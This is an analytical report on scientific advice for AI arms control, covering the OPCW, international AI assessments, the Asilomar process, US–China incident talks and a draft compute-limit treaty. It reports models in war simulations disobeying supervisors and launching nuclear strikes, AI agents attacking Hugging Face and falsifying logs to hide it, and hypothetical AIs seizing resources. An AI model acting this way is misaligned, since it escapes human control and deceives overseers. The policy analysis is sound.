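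The group's mix of expertise suited its questions, because a chemist can judge whether a route that an AI program suggests would work in a laboratory, and a software developer can explain who has access to the program. The group also heard from the OPCW's own staff about how inspections work. The United States and the European Union helped pay for its work, and China hosted one of its three full meetings, in Shanghai.

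No employee of OpenAI or Anthropic was a member of the group or an invited speaker, but the group used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to combine members' contributions into draft text for the report, which experts then reviewed. The group decided that human review remained essential at every stage.

### What the working group advised

The group found that AI programs already speed up the search for ways to make a chemical and can predict properties such as toxicity. These abilities help both inspectors and people who want to make weapons. The group paid particular attention to automated laboratories, where AI software directs machines that run experiments. Someone using one remotely would need less hands-on skill, so the usual signs of a weapons programme, such as skilled staff and specialised equipment in one place, might not appear.

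Several of the report's 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's routine work. Member states must send the OPCW declarations about their chemical activities, and the group wants software that turns these into searchable data, with an expert approving each record. The group also wants the OPCW to hire data scientists and software engineers, test AI models for identifying chemicals, and train inspectors in simulated facilities.

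To address misuse, the group also recommends that the OPCW draw up a list of warning signs for national authorities, which could include unusual patterns of queries on synthesis software or the acquisition of toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason. It recommends that the OPCW keep an up-to-date list of companies that sell such software, especially those that let the public use it without identity checks, and explain the risks to them. Chemical.AI, which sells this kind of software, had an employee in the group. This does not show that the company weakened the advice, but the group recommended only awareness and "active governance approaches" for these companies, and it would be useful to know whether anyone argued for compulsory identity checks.

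The group recommends that the OPCW explore AI tools that map the chemicals related to known warfare agents and search for new ways to make them, especially from ingredients that no treaty controls. Such a map could help inspectors decide what to look for, but it could also help a poisoner choose chemicals. The results would therefore have to stay secret, so independent chemists could do little to check them.

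The group also concluded that no single assessment could remain sufficient, given the pace of change. The March 2026 report came nearly two years after the director-general's first meeting with experts.

### Whether member states have to respond

The working group's advice goes through the board to the director-general, who publishes a formal response to the board's reports, as he did in OPCW (2025). Member states do not have to accept the recommendations or explain why they reject them. The board planned to meet from 5 to 8 May 2026, according to OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025).

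Member states have one relevant duty under the convention, which is to take scientific developments into account when they review it every five years. The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC* identifies contributing to these reviews as the board's only explicit end purpose. The next review is due by 2028, so AI should come before the member states then, even if they do nothing about the report in the meantime.

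Only the last of the group's 16 recommendations gives member states a task, which is to pair countries that have advanced AI skills with countries that are still developing them. The rest are mainly for the OPCW and its staff, so the director-general can start on much of the work himself, although he needs member states to approve the budget for new staff.

Under the convention, member states should first seek consensus, but they can decide by a two-thirds majority if that fails. In 2021 they decided by 85 votes to 10 that using aerosolised chemicals that act on the central nervous system for law enforcement is inconsistent with the convention. The board had studied such chemicals for years. The autonomous weapons talks require consensus, so any one of the ten opponents could have blocked the decision under those rules.

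The OPCW's members agreed to ban chemical weapons before they set up its scientific advisory board, so the scientists advise on how to apply an existing rule. An AI body could not easily copy this advantage. In the autonomous weapons talks, an adviser who defines a weapon also helps decide whether governments will ban it, so delegates have more reason to want advisers who agree with them.

### Assessments that serve no negotiation

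The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a much broader audience. At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, world leaders asked for a shared scientific assessment. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio leads the project. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its Expert Advisory Panel (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The panel gives only technical feedback, and neither it nor the report endorses any policy. An independent team of writers makes the final decisions about the text.

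Company researchers can review the draft. The 18 companies listed as reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer. None of the writers lists a frontier developer as their employer. A company can point out a mistake or supply a missing result, but the writers decide what to change. Developers have less influence this way than they would with a seat on the OPCW's working group, and the writers must rely on what companies volunteer in their comments and published papers.

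Governments have found the report easier to support because it does not discuss policy. The panel includes nominees from China, India, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, whose governments would struggle to agree on what to do about AI. The United States is not on the published list of countries with nominees, although most of the leading AI developers are based there.

The AI report has a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, so no government has to stand by its findings. If a diplomat quotes it in a negotiation, the other side can say that it never agreed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for the UN, instead has governments approve its summaries line by line. This is slow and can weaken the wording, but it makes it harder for a government to later dispute a sentence it approved.

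A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. The February 2026 edition states that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If that rate continued, the half-hour figure would be too low by a factor of three by the time the next edition came out.

The second assessment comes from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Company researchers are eligible if they disclose their interests, whereas the EU's scientific panel excludes them. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 over US objections.

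The panel finished its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026), in July. It covers the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and, like the Bengio report, is meant to inform policy without prescribing it. Governments discuss the panel's findings at a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue does not negotiate treaties, but it gives the panel a more definite audience than the Bengio report has.

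The General Assembly also limited the scientific panel to non-military uses of AI, so its mandate does not cover the UN negotiation about AI in weapons. Delegates to that negotiation in Geneva have to find technical advice elsewhere. The limit probably made the panel acceptable to more governments, since military powers rarely want an international body to study their weapons.

### The Asilomar meeting

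On 8 and 9 April 2026, more than 100 people met in Pacific Grove, California, to discuss what AI means for nuclear and biological weapons. They came from universities, think tanks, governments, US national laboratories and AI companies. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies organised the meeting as the first step in what it calls the Asilomar process. The name recalls a 1975 conference at the same site, where biologists agreed on precautions for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms.

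In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) explain why the organisers, including themselves, wanted these people together. AI developers know what their models can do but may not recognise which abilities would help a weapons programme. Weapons experts know where such programmes get stuck but often cannot access a model before its release. The national laboratories are particularly useful because some of them design nuclear weapons. Their staff can judge whether a model's answer is dangerous, although secrecy rules may prevent them from explaining why to the model's developer.

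The organisers think public debate concentrates too much on human extinction and on a terrorist building a "bomb in a cave" with AI's help. They are more concerned about the risks between these extremes. Someone who wants a nuclear weapon still needs fissile material and precision manufacturing, which a chatbot cannot supply. But AI might help a technically advanced state get past a difficult stage in designing a weapon. It might also affect how a nuclear-armed government interprets a warning of attack, or lead that government to believe it has a brief chance to strike first.

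After the meeting the conference secretariat published seven principles:

1. AI must protect human survival.
2. Decisions to use nuclear weapons must remain under meaningful human control.
3. The governance of AI must strengthen nonproliferation and strategic stability.
4. AI developers must contribute to governing risks in advance.
5. Monitoring and verification that use AI must be responsible and ethical.
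6. The governance of AI must include the whole world.
7. AI must not enable disinformation or attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

Few people in the room would have objected to any of these principles, which limits their effect. Only the fourth is explicitly addressed to AI developers, and it does not specify what they should contribute. A more useful version might call on companies to let cleared experts test a model for weapons knowledge before its release, and to delay the release if the experts found a serious problem, though companies might not accept this. The second principle repeats the phrase "meaningful human control", whose ambiguity troubled the delegates in Geneva. The phrase is still ambiguous here, but it is easier to apply to a nuclear launch, which is a single decision by a few people, than to a swarm of drones.

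Shaw and colleagues say that several leading AI companies and multiple states, which they do not name, have endorsed the need for a continuing process. Endorsing further meetings is a much smaller commitment than adopting the principles.

The biologists of 1975 had more leverage over one another than frontier AI developers do. Many depended on public grants, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made safety guidelines a condition of its funding. Frontier AI developers pay for their own research, so no funder can impose the Asilomar principles on them in the same way. Governments could write the principles into contracts when they buy AI for their armed forces or laboratories.

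The process does fill a gap. In 2026, negotiators at a conference to review the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty removed every reference to AI from the draft final document, and the conference then failed to agree on a final version. The Biological Weapons Convention has no effective way of checking compliance. People at an informal meeting can discuss AI without first persuading every government to put it on the agenda, just as participants in the Pugwash conferences could discuss nuclear weapons.

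The second conference is planned for April 2027, with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab as partners. Shaw and colleagues want it to include more people from outside the West, and more companies that do not yet regard nuclear and biological weapons as their concern. The UN institute already works with diplomats in Geneva, so its involvement could make it easier to reach negotiators.

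### Should AI researchers lead?

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz (2026) of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, argue that AI researchers should go beyond advising and take a leading role in arms control, together with specialists in diplomacy. They say arms control has reduced catastrophic risks in the past by limiting what made each side fear the other. But they argue that diplomats and inspectors are not ready for military AI, because nobody has fully understood or formally defined the problems it raises, and that defining and measuring those problems requires AI researchers.

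Their evidence for the danger comes partly from simulations. Researchers told five language models to act as the leaders of imaginary countries and gave them choices ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In a later study of 12 newer models, some disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. These studies tested chatbots in invented crises, and armed forces might train and restrict their own systems differently. But the results are a good reason to test a system before giving it any such role.

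Fujimoto and Benz conclude that there is currently no way to verify whether an advanced AI model will make a decision that leads to catastrophic escalation. They compare this with a problem that inspectors faced under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Experts developed a detector that told the two missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off, and both governments could trust it because it measured something physical. No comparable instrument exists for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what goes on inside models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

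They also argue that if governments used today's models in military decisions, no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced. This is true only of agreements about how a model will behave, and many agreements would not depend on that. If a treaty limited the number of missiles, inspectors could still count them, whatever software the generals used. Governments could also agree to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. That would be hard to verify, but inspectors would need to check where a system was installed and what it was connected to, and would not have to predict its reasoning.

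Agreements can also exist without verification. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. The work was done at a two-day research event, so the exact share may be imprecise, but the general finding is clear enough. The convention that hosts the autonomous weapons talks has banned blinding lasers since 1995 without an inspection system. But such agreements offer little protection against a government that decides to cheat, which is more likely when it considers the weapon decisive.

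The same study raises a more serious problem for Fujimoto and Benz. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade, even though seismometers and satellites had not got worse. Wan and colleagues attribute the decline to politics, because rivals no longer both felt vulnerable and trusted each other enough to allow inspections. If they are right, better tools for inspecting AI would not by themselves persuade governments to admit inspectors. Fujimoto and Benz partly accept this. They describe getting all the major powers to be open about military AI as a seemingly "insurmountable hurdle", and they concede that it may be too early for AI arms control. For now, they see more promise in confidence-building measures.

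Decades of negotiation failed to produce a verification system for biological weapons. Verification is difficult because many governments and companies do the research, the equipment is widely available, and most of the work has peaceful uses. AI shares all three problems, and software is easier to hide than a laboratory.

One of their proposals is to limit the computing power used for military AI, which inspectors could in principle measure. They suspect that computing power is more closely related to particular dangers in military systems than in general ones, and propose research to test this. One reason to doubt it is that a drone can recognise and attack a vehicle with a small model running on a cheap chip, so a limit on computing power might affect a military planning system but not the most common autonomous weapons.

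Fujimoto and Benz's argument is stronger if "lead" means leading the technical research, which nobody else can do, than if it means leading the diplomacy. They themselves describe partnerships between AI companies and defence contractors, so a government would have good reason to ask who employs a researcher before letting that researcher define which weapons to ban.

Researchers can start work before the major powers agree on a treaty, as the Group of Scientific Experts did. The Red Cross's proposed ban on "unpredictable" weapons gives them a specific problem to work on. They could build harmless test systems, run them in unfamiliar conditions at laboratories in several countries, and see whether the laboratories agree on which systems are unpredictable. The governmental experts in Geneva have until 2028 to decide what their instrument should contain, and a shared test would help them even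 if the laboratories disagreed at first.

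## US–China talks on AI and the step to a formal agreement

Any limit on the most capable AI systems would depend on the United States and China, because nearly all the companies that can build them are based there. In 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Trade negotiators did much of the preparation, and neither government has announced which technical experts, if any, will take part.

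### Who advises each government

President Trump gets advice on AI from the Super Intelligence Force, from his council of outside advisers and from the federal testing centre, but none of these leads the talks with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads them with the trade representative, Jamieson Greer. No published rule requires either of them to consult the testing centre before a meeting.

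China's science ministry set up a standing committee, the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee, in 2019, led by Xue Lan, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The committee published principles for responsible AI that year and a code of ethics in 2021. Like the American commissions, it advises but cannot make rules.

China's counterpart to the American and British testing institutes is a network, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025 and brings together universities, state research institutes and laboratories. The association represents China in discussions with foreign safety institutes, while its members do the research and testing. A foreign official who wants China's findings on a particular model may therefore have to find out which member tested it.

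Scientists sometimes address China's top leaders in person. The Politburo, the group of about two dozen officials who lead the Communist Party, invites experts to its study sessions. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured on AI at one in April 2025. These lectures give scientists more direct access to a head of government than any American commission has had, but they are a poor setting for experts to air a dispute.

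Chinese developers participate partly through their executives. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a January 2025 meeting where Premier Li Qiang asked for comments on the government's plans for the year. The previous month, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, had signed safety commitments through an industry alliance with close ties to the government.

Since 2023, Chinese law has also required developers to file a safety assessment with the internet regulator before they offer many kinds of generative AI to the public. The American testing centre can only ask developers for similar information. But the Chinese assessments deal heavily with forbidden political content, so a regulator could read many of them without learning whether a model could break out of its test environment.

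Talking to Americans is harder for these researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly out of fear that they would reveal confidential information.

### The Geneva talks of May 2024

In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI, a month after Kissinger and Allison had called for the two leaders to discuss it. Their delegations met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation.

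The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to US restrictions on their technology industry. The delegations issued no joint statement and did not meet again before Biden left office.

American critics complained that Beijing had sent diplomats to a meeting that needed engineers. An expert on relations with Washington can protest about export controls but probably cannot explain how a Chinese company checks whether its model will help someone write malicious software. The complaint is a little unfair, because the Chinese side also included officials from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator, and Chhabra and Center, on the American side, were policy officials too.

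China also had a reason not to send engineers to the talks. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials argue safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a good argument for persuading sceptics in Washington, but an official in Beijing could take it as a warning, since engineers who understand those vulnerabilities are the people most likely to reveal them.

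The most concrete result of the Biden years came in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They needed little technical advice to agree on this, because few people make that decision.

### What scientists agreed unofficially

Researchers had meanwhile begun their own talks. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023 with two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. The participants met in England that October, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025.

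In Beijing they agreed on five "red lines" that no AI system should cross. An AI should not:

- copy or improve itself without human approval and help;
- take steps to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- help people to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out serious cyberattacks on its own;
- deceive its makers about whether it might cross the other lines.

The Venice statement dealt more with institutions. The scientists wanted each country to have an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents, and they wanted these authorities to agree on basic measures such as registering models and setting "tripwires" that would signal danger. They also asked governments to fund independent research on verification.

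Some of the participants were close to the Chinese government. Xue Lan, who chairs the national expert committee, signed the Beijing statement, as did Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Xue could have described the red lines to the officials his committee advises, but there is no public record of what he told them.

There is even less evidence that the scientists influenced policy. The Venice scientists asked for cooperation on incidents two years before the governments agreed to an incident channel, but so did others. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (christian.r, 2024) quotes the Beijing scientists' warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity" in support of a hotline, so their work reached at least one person writing policy proposals. By September 2026, however, American officials had a more immediate reason to act, because OpenAI's agents had attacked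 Hugging Face that summer.

The scientists' dialogues drew most of their Western members from universities, but a separate series of private meetings included AI companies. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met twice in Geneva in 2023 with experts from Tsinghua and other state-backed Chinese institutions. The American, British and Chinese governments knew about the meetings. China's leading technology companies did not attend, so the American developers were explaining their concerns to academics and policy experts rather than to their Chinese competitors.

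### How trade negotiators took over

Official contact resumed in 2026. After Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) calls the planned meeting the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

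According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the trade teams took charge because they met often and had kept their channel open through several rounds of negotiation, whereas the 2024 talks had relied on diplomats and science officials. The drawback, according to the analysis, was that the AI talks were likely to lean towards trade questions such as export controls.

On Sunday 20 September 2026, at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan, Bessent proposed that the US and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent and Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang. Greer said that export controls on chips and chip-making equipment were not part of the discussion, though Beijing wanted to reopen that subject more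 than any other.

Keeping chips out of the talks probably made an agreement on incidents easier to reach. It also meant China was joining a safety arrangement without getting what it most wanted, so it had little to lose by carrying out the arrangement slowly.

Xi visited Washington later that week, and the governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel on 25 and 26 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November. The Americans called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's reply that it "respects the US side's wording", but the ministry went on using "artificial intelligence". The difference in names does no harm for now, but officials will need a more exact term than either if they ever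 have to define which systems an agreement covers.

Bessent gave the fullest account of the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in control. He also confirmed that they would set up a direct channel for alerts. China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention testing methods.

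### Who would answer, and what they would report

Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that official statements also did not define a reportable incident or explain what either side should do after an alert.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said one likely trigger for the channel was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as that caused by an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

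This choice would have affected whether Washington had to tell Beijing when one American company's agents attacked Hugging Face, another American company. Triolo's definition would cover the attack. Chan's probably would not, because no hospital or power station stopped working. Under Bessent's test, someone in Washington would have had to decide whether the attack was a national security event, and the channel has no published criteria for that decision.

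With a low threshold, the two governments would exchange many reports, each an admission that a company had lost control of something, and officials would be tempted to leave out the embarrassing ones. A high threshold would mean few alerts, but staff on both sides would get little practice and might not know one another when a crisis came.

A government that receives an alert also has to judge whether it is true. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government that had launched an attack could report it as an accident. To tell the difference, the receiving government would want to know which model was involved, what instructions it had and what it did. Logs would help, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. An official without technical training would have to trust the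 sender or assume the incident was an attack.

The strongest reason for putting engineers on a US–China AI channel is that the existing hotline and defence telephone link reach leaders and military officers, who would have to find an expert first. Triolo thinks such a channel would need dedicated technical staff, who could work from existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a dedicated line through which American officials could quickly reach "technically capable" Chinese counterparts. Its examples of incidents include the theft of a leading model by criminals and a compromised AI system that attacks infrastructure in several countries.

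Lawfare describes a harder case, in which China learns that an AI in a third country is amassing money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China might have only minutes to coordinate a response with the United States. A channel for countries to report their own accidents might not cover this case.

Triolo thinks the channel first requires domestic rules that make companies report incidents. China has partly met this condition. Since November 2025, its network operators have had to report major cybersecurity incidents within hours. It is less clear whether a developer must report an agent that misbehaves without causing such an incident. The American protocol for early warnings is still being prepared.

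Either side can leave a call on a telephone line unanswered, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when his American counterpart called after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren therefore propose regular meetings with a narrow scope, modelled on talks about safety at sea that the two armed forces have held since 1998. Staff who meet routinely can agree on terms and procedures before they need them. Even the maritime talks depend on politics, however, and China cancelled a round in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan.

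### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, and Beijing had threatened to retaliate.

Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) adds that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. The plan could include the working rules of the incident channel, but neither side has promised this. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

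The main news on AI came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement.

Bessent's wording also varied within a single interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

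A rule covering any military decision would require a person to approve each shot by a ship's defence system, which may have a few seconds to shoot down a missile. A rule covering only the launch of major operations would let a general approve an offensive and leave every later choice of target to machines. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

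An engineer at the talks could have asked which of these the presidents meant. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, wants clear rules on which decisions must stay with people, because commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also complains that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war. American and Chinese specialists could prepare such scenarios together without exchanging secrets about their weapons.

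It is unclear whether the technical exchange due in November took place separately from the summit. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What a treaty would ask of developers

A treaty could stop an AI company's main work, while a dialogue requires at most information from it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a detailed draft of such a treaty, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues wrote as a proposal for a coalition led by the United States and China. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that considers superhuman AI an extinction risk, published it in November 2025.

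The draft would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Developers could carry out runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of an existing model. Without it, a company could keep improving a finished model.

To enforce these limits, governments would track AI chips from the factory onwards. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a facility that inspectors could monitor. The draft would also ban research that brought superhuman AI closer or made the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers and work inside the riskiest organisations.

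A new international organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would do the monitoring and revise the technical limits. Its staff would have far more influence than the advisers on any national commission, because changing one of those limits could make a company's project illegal.

### Checking a model against the limit

An inspector can estimate training compute from two numbers. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. The other is the number of tokens in its training text. The usual formula is:

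training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for each training token. About two (a multiplication and an addition) happen when the model makes its prediction, and about four more happen when the training program works out how to correct it.

Frontier developers rarely publish either number for their newest models, so the examples here are older models whose developers, Meta and DeepSeek, did.

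| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | Allowed under supervision |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion in use per token | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 times the limit |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 times the limit |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38 times the limit |

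For the first model, the calculation is 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³. Two of Meta's three models, all released in 2024, exceed the limit. The draft would therefore limit developers to training runs smaller than those of several years ago.

DeepSeek-V3 shows why calculating training compute requires an expert. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. An inspector who put the total into the formula would get 6.0 × 10²⁵ operations, about 18 times the correct figure. A treaty would have to specify which number to use, and its drafters would have to keep up with new designs that complicate the count in other ways.

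Inspectors can also check a declaration without seeing the model. An H100 can carry out about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A cluster of 16,000 would need about 69 days to train the largest model in the table, but it would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 43 hours. An inspector who visited once a month could easily miss a forbidden run, so monitoring would have to be continuous.

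### Why the limit would need constant revision

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. Suppose efficiency triples every year. A model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would then need a third as much after one year and a ninth after two:

10²⁴ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²³

If the limit stayed at 10²⁴ FLOP, after two years a developer could legally train a model as good as one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ today, which is more than either DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3 70B used. To keep equally capable models off limits, the technical body would have to lower the limit to about 1.1 × 10²³. A training run the size of Llama 3 8B's, legal when the treaty was signed, would then exceed the limit.

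The rule about small clusters would weaken in the same way. Sixteen H100 chips would take about five years to carry out 10²⁴ operations, which is too slow to be a concern. After two years of such progress, the same chips could match the result in less than seven months, and inspectors would have no right to enter the room where they were running.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, nearly tripling efficiency each year, with a margin of error from 5 to 14 months. After two years, the limit should be about 3.6 × 10²² if the halving time is 5 months and about 3.0 × 10²³ if it is 14 months, so experts who accept the same study could disagree about the right limit by a factor of eight.

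Such a dispute would resemble the one over seismic signals after 1958, when scientists divided by nationality over how to interpret a few measurements. It might be worse, because the best data on efficiency belong to companies that keep their methods secret and would lose money from a lower limit. The draft responds by prohibiting research into more efficient training. This should slow the problem, but the technical body would still need people who understood the newest methods, and their colleagues would no longer be allowed to develop them.

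### Objections to a treaty

Some critics think a treaty would fail because governments would cheat. In 2023, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argued against global control of AI because he doubted that rival powers would accept or obey it. He preferred continuing communication and flexible standards. The history of biological weapons supports his doubt. The Soviet Union signed the ban in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people.

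Supporters of the draft can reply that the biological weapons ban had no inspectors, whereas their treaty starts from chips, which are hard to make and come from few factories. This is a reasonable answer today, but it will be weaker if China makes more of its own chips. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they were allowed to buy, because they were trying to build a domestic supply, although he thought they were probably many years behind. American sales records don't cover chips made in Chinese factories for Chinese customers, so the treaty would then depend on access to those factories.

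Dodge and Hochberg object to the aim itself, so better inspections would not satisfy them. The Trump administration shares at least part of this outlook. Bessent describes America's technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. On this view, a limit that binds both countries equally hurts the country in the lead more.

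That reasoning is strongest if the main danger is a Chinese system under China's control. It applies less to the danger of a country losing control of its own AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were American, and a bigger lead over China would not have stopped them. Scher and his colleagues think that a sufficiently advanced system would threaten everyone, including the country that built it. People who accept this have good reason to give up a lead, while others will see the draft as a precaution that sacrifices a great deal. Inspectors cannot settle this disagreement, and AI researchers currently can't either, because they are divided over it themselves.

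Scher and his colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, propose seating technical experts beside senior officials in the talks, a step that would not need a treaty. Chan suggests starting with small exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hinder even those. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He still sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks.

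Critics of a treaty can support these contacts, because the contacts limit nobody's research and depend less on trust than a treaty would. If one side sends only diplomats, the other loses a few days. The contacts would also produce some of what a treaty would need later, such as common definitions and experience of testing the same systems. Treaty opponents like Dodge and Hochberg may be suspicious of them for that reason.

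Testing methods would be a sensible place to begin, since Bessent has already put them on the American agenda. The two sides could give the same openly available model the same harmless task, such as finding flaws in a practice network, and compare scores. If the scores differed, the engineers would have to find out whether one team had given the model more time or better tools. Each government would only have to send people who could run the test, without revealing an unreleased model or a classified test.
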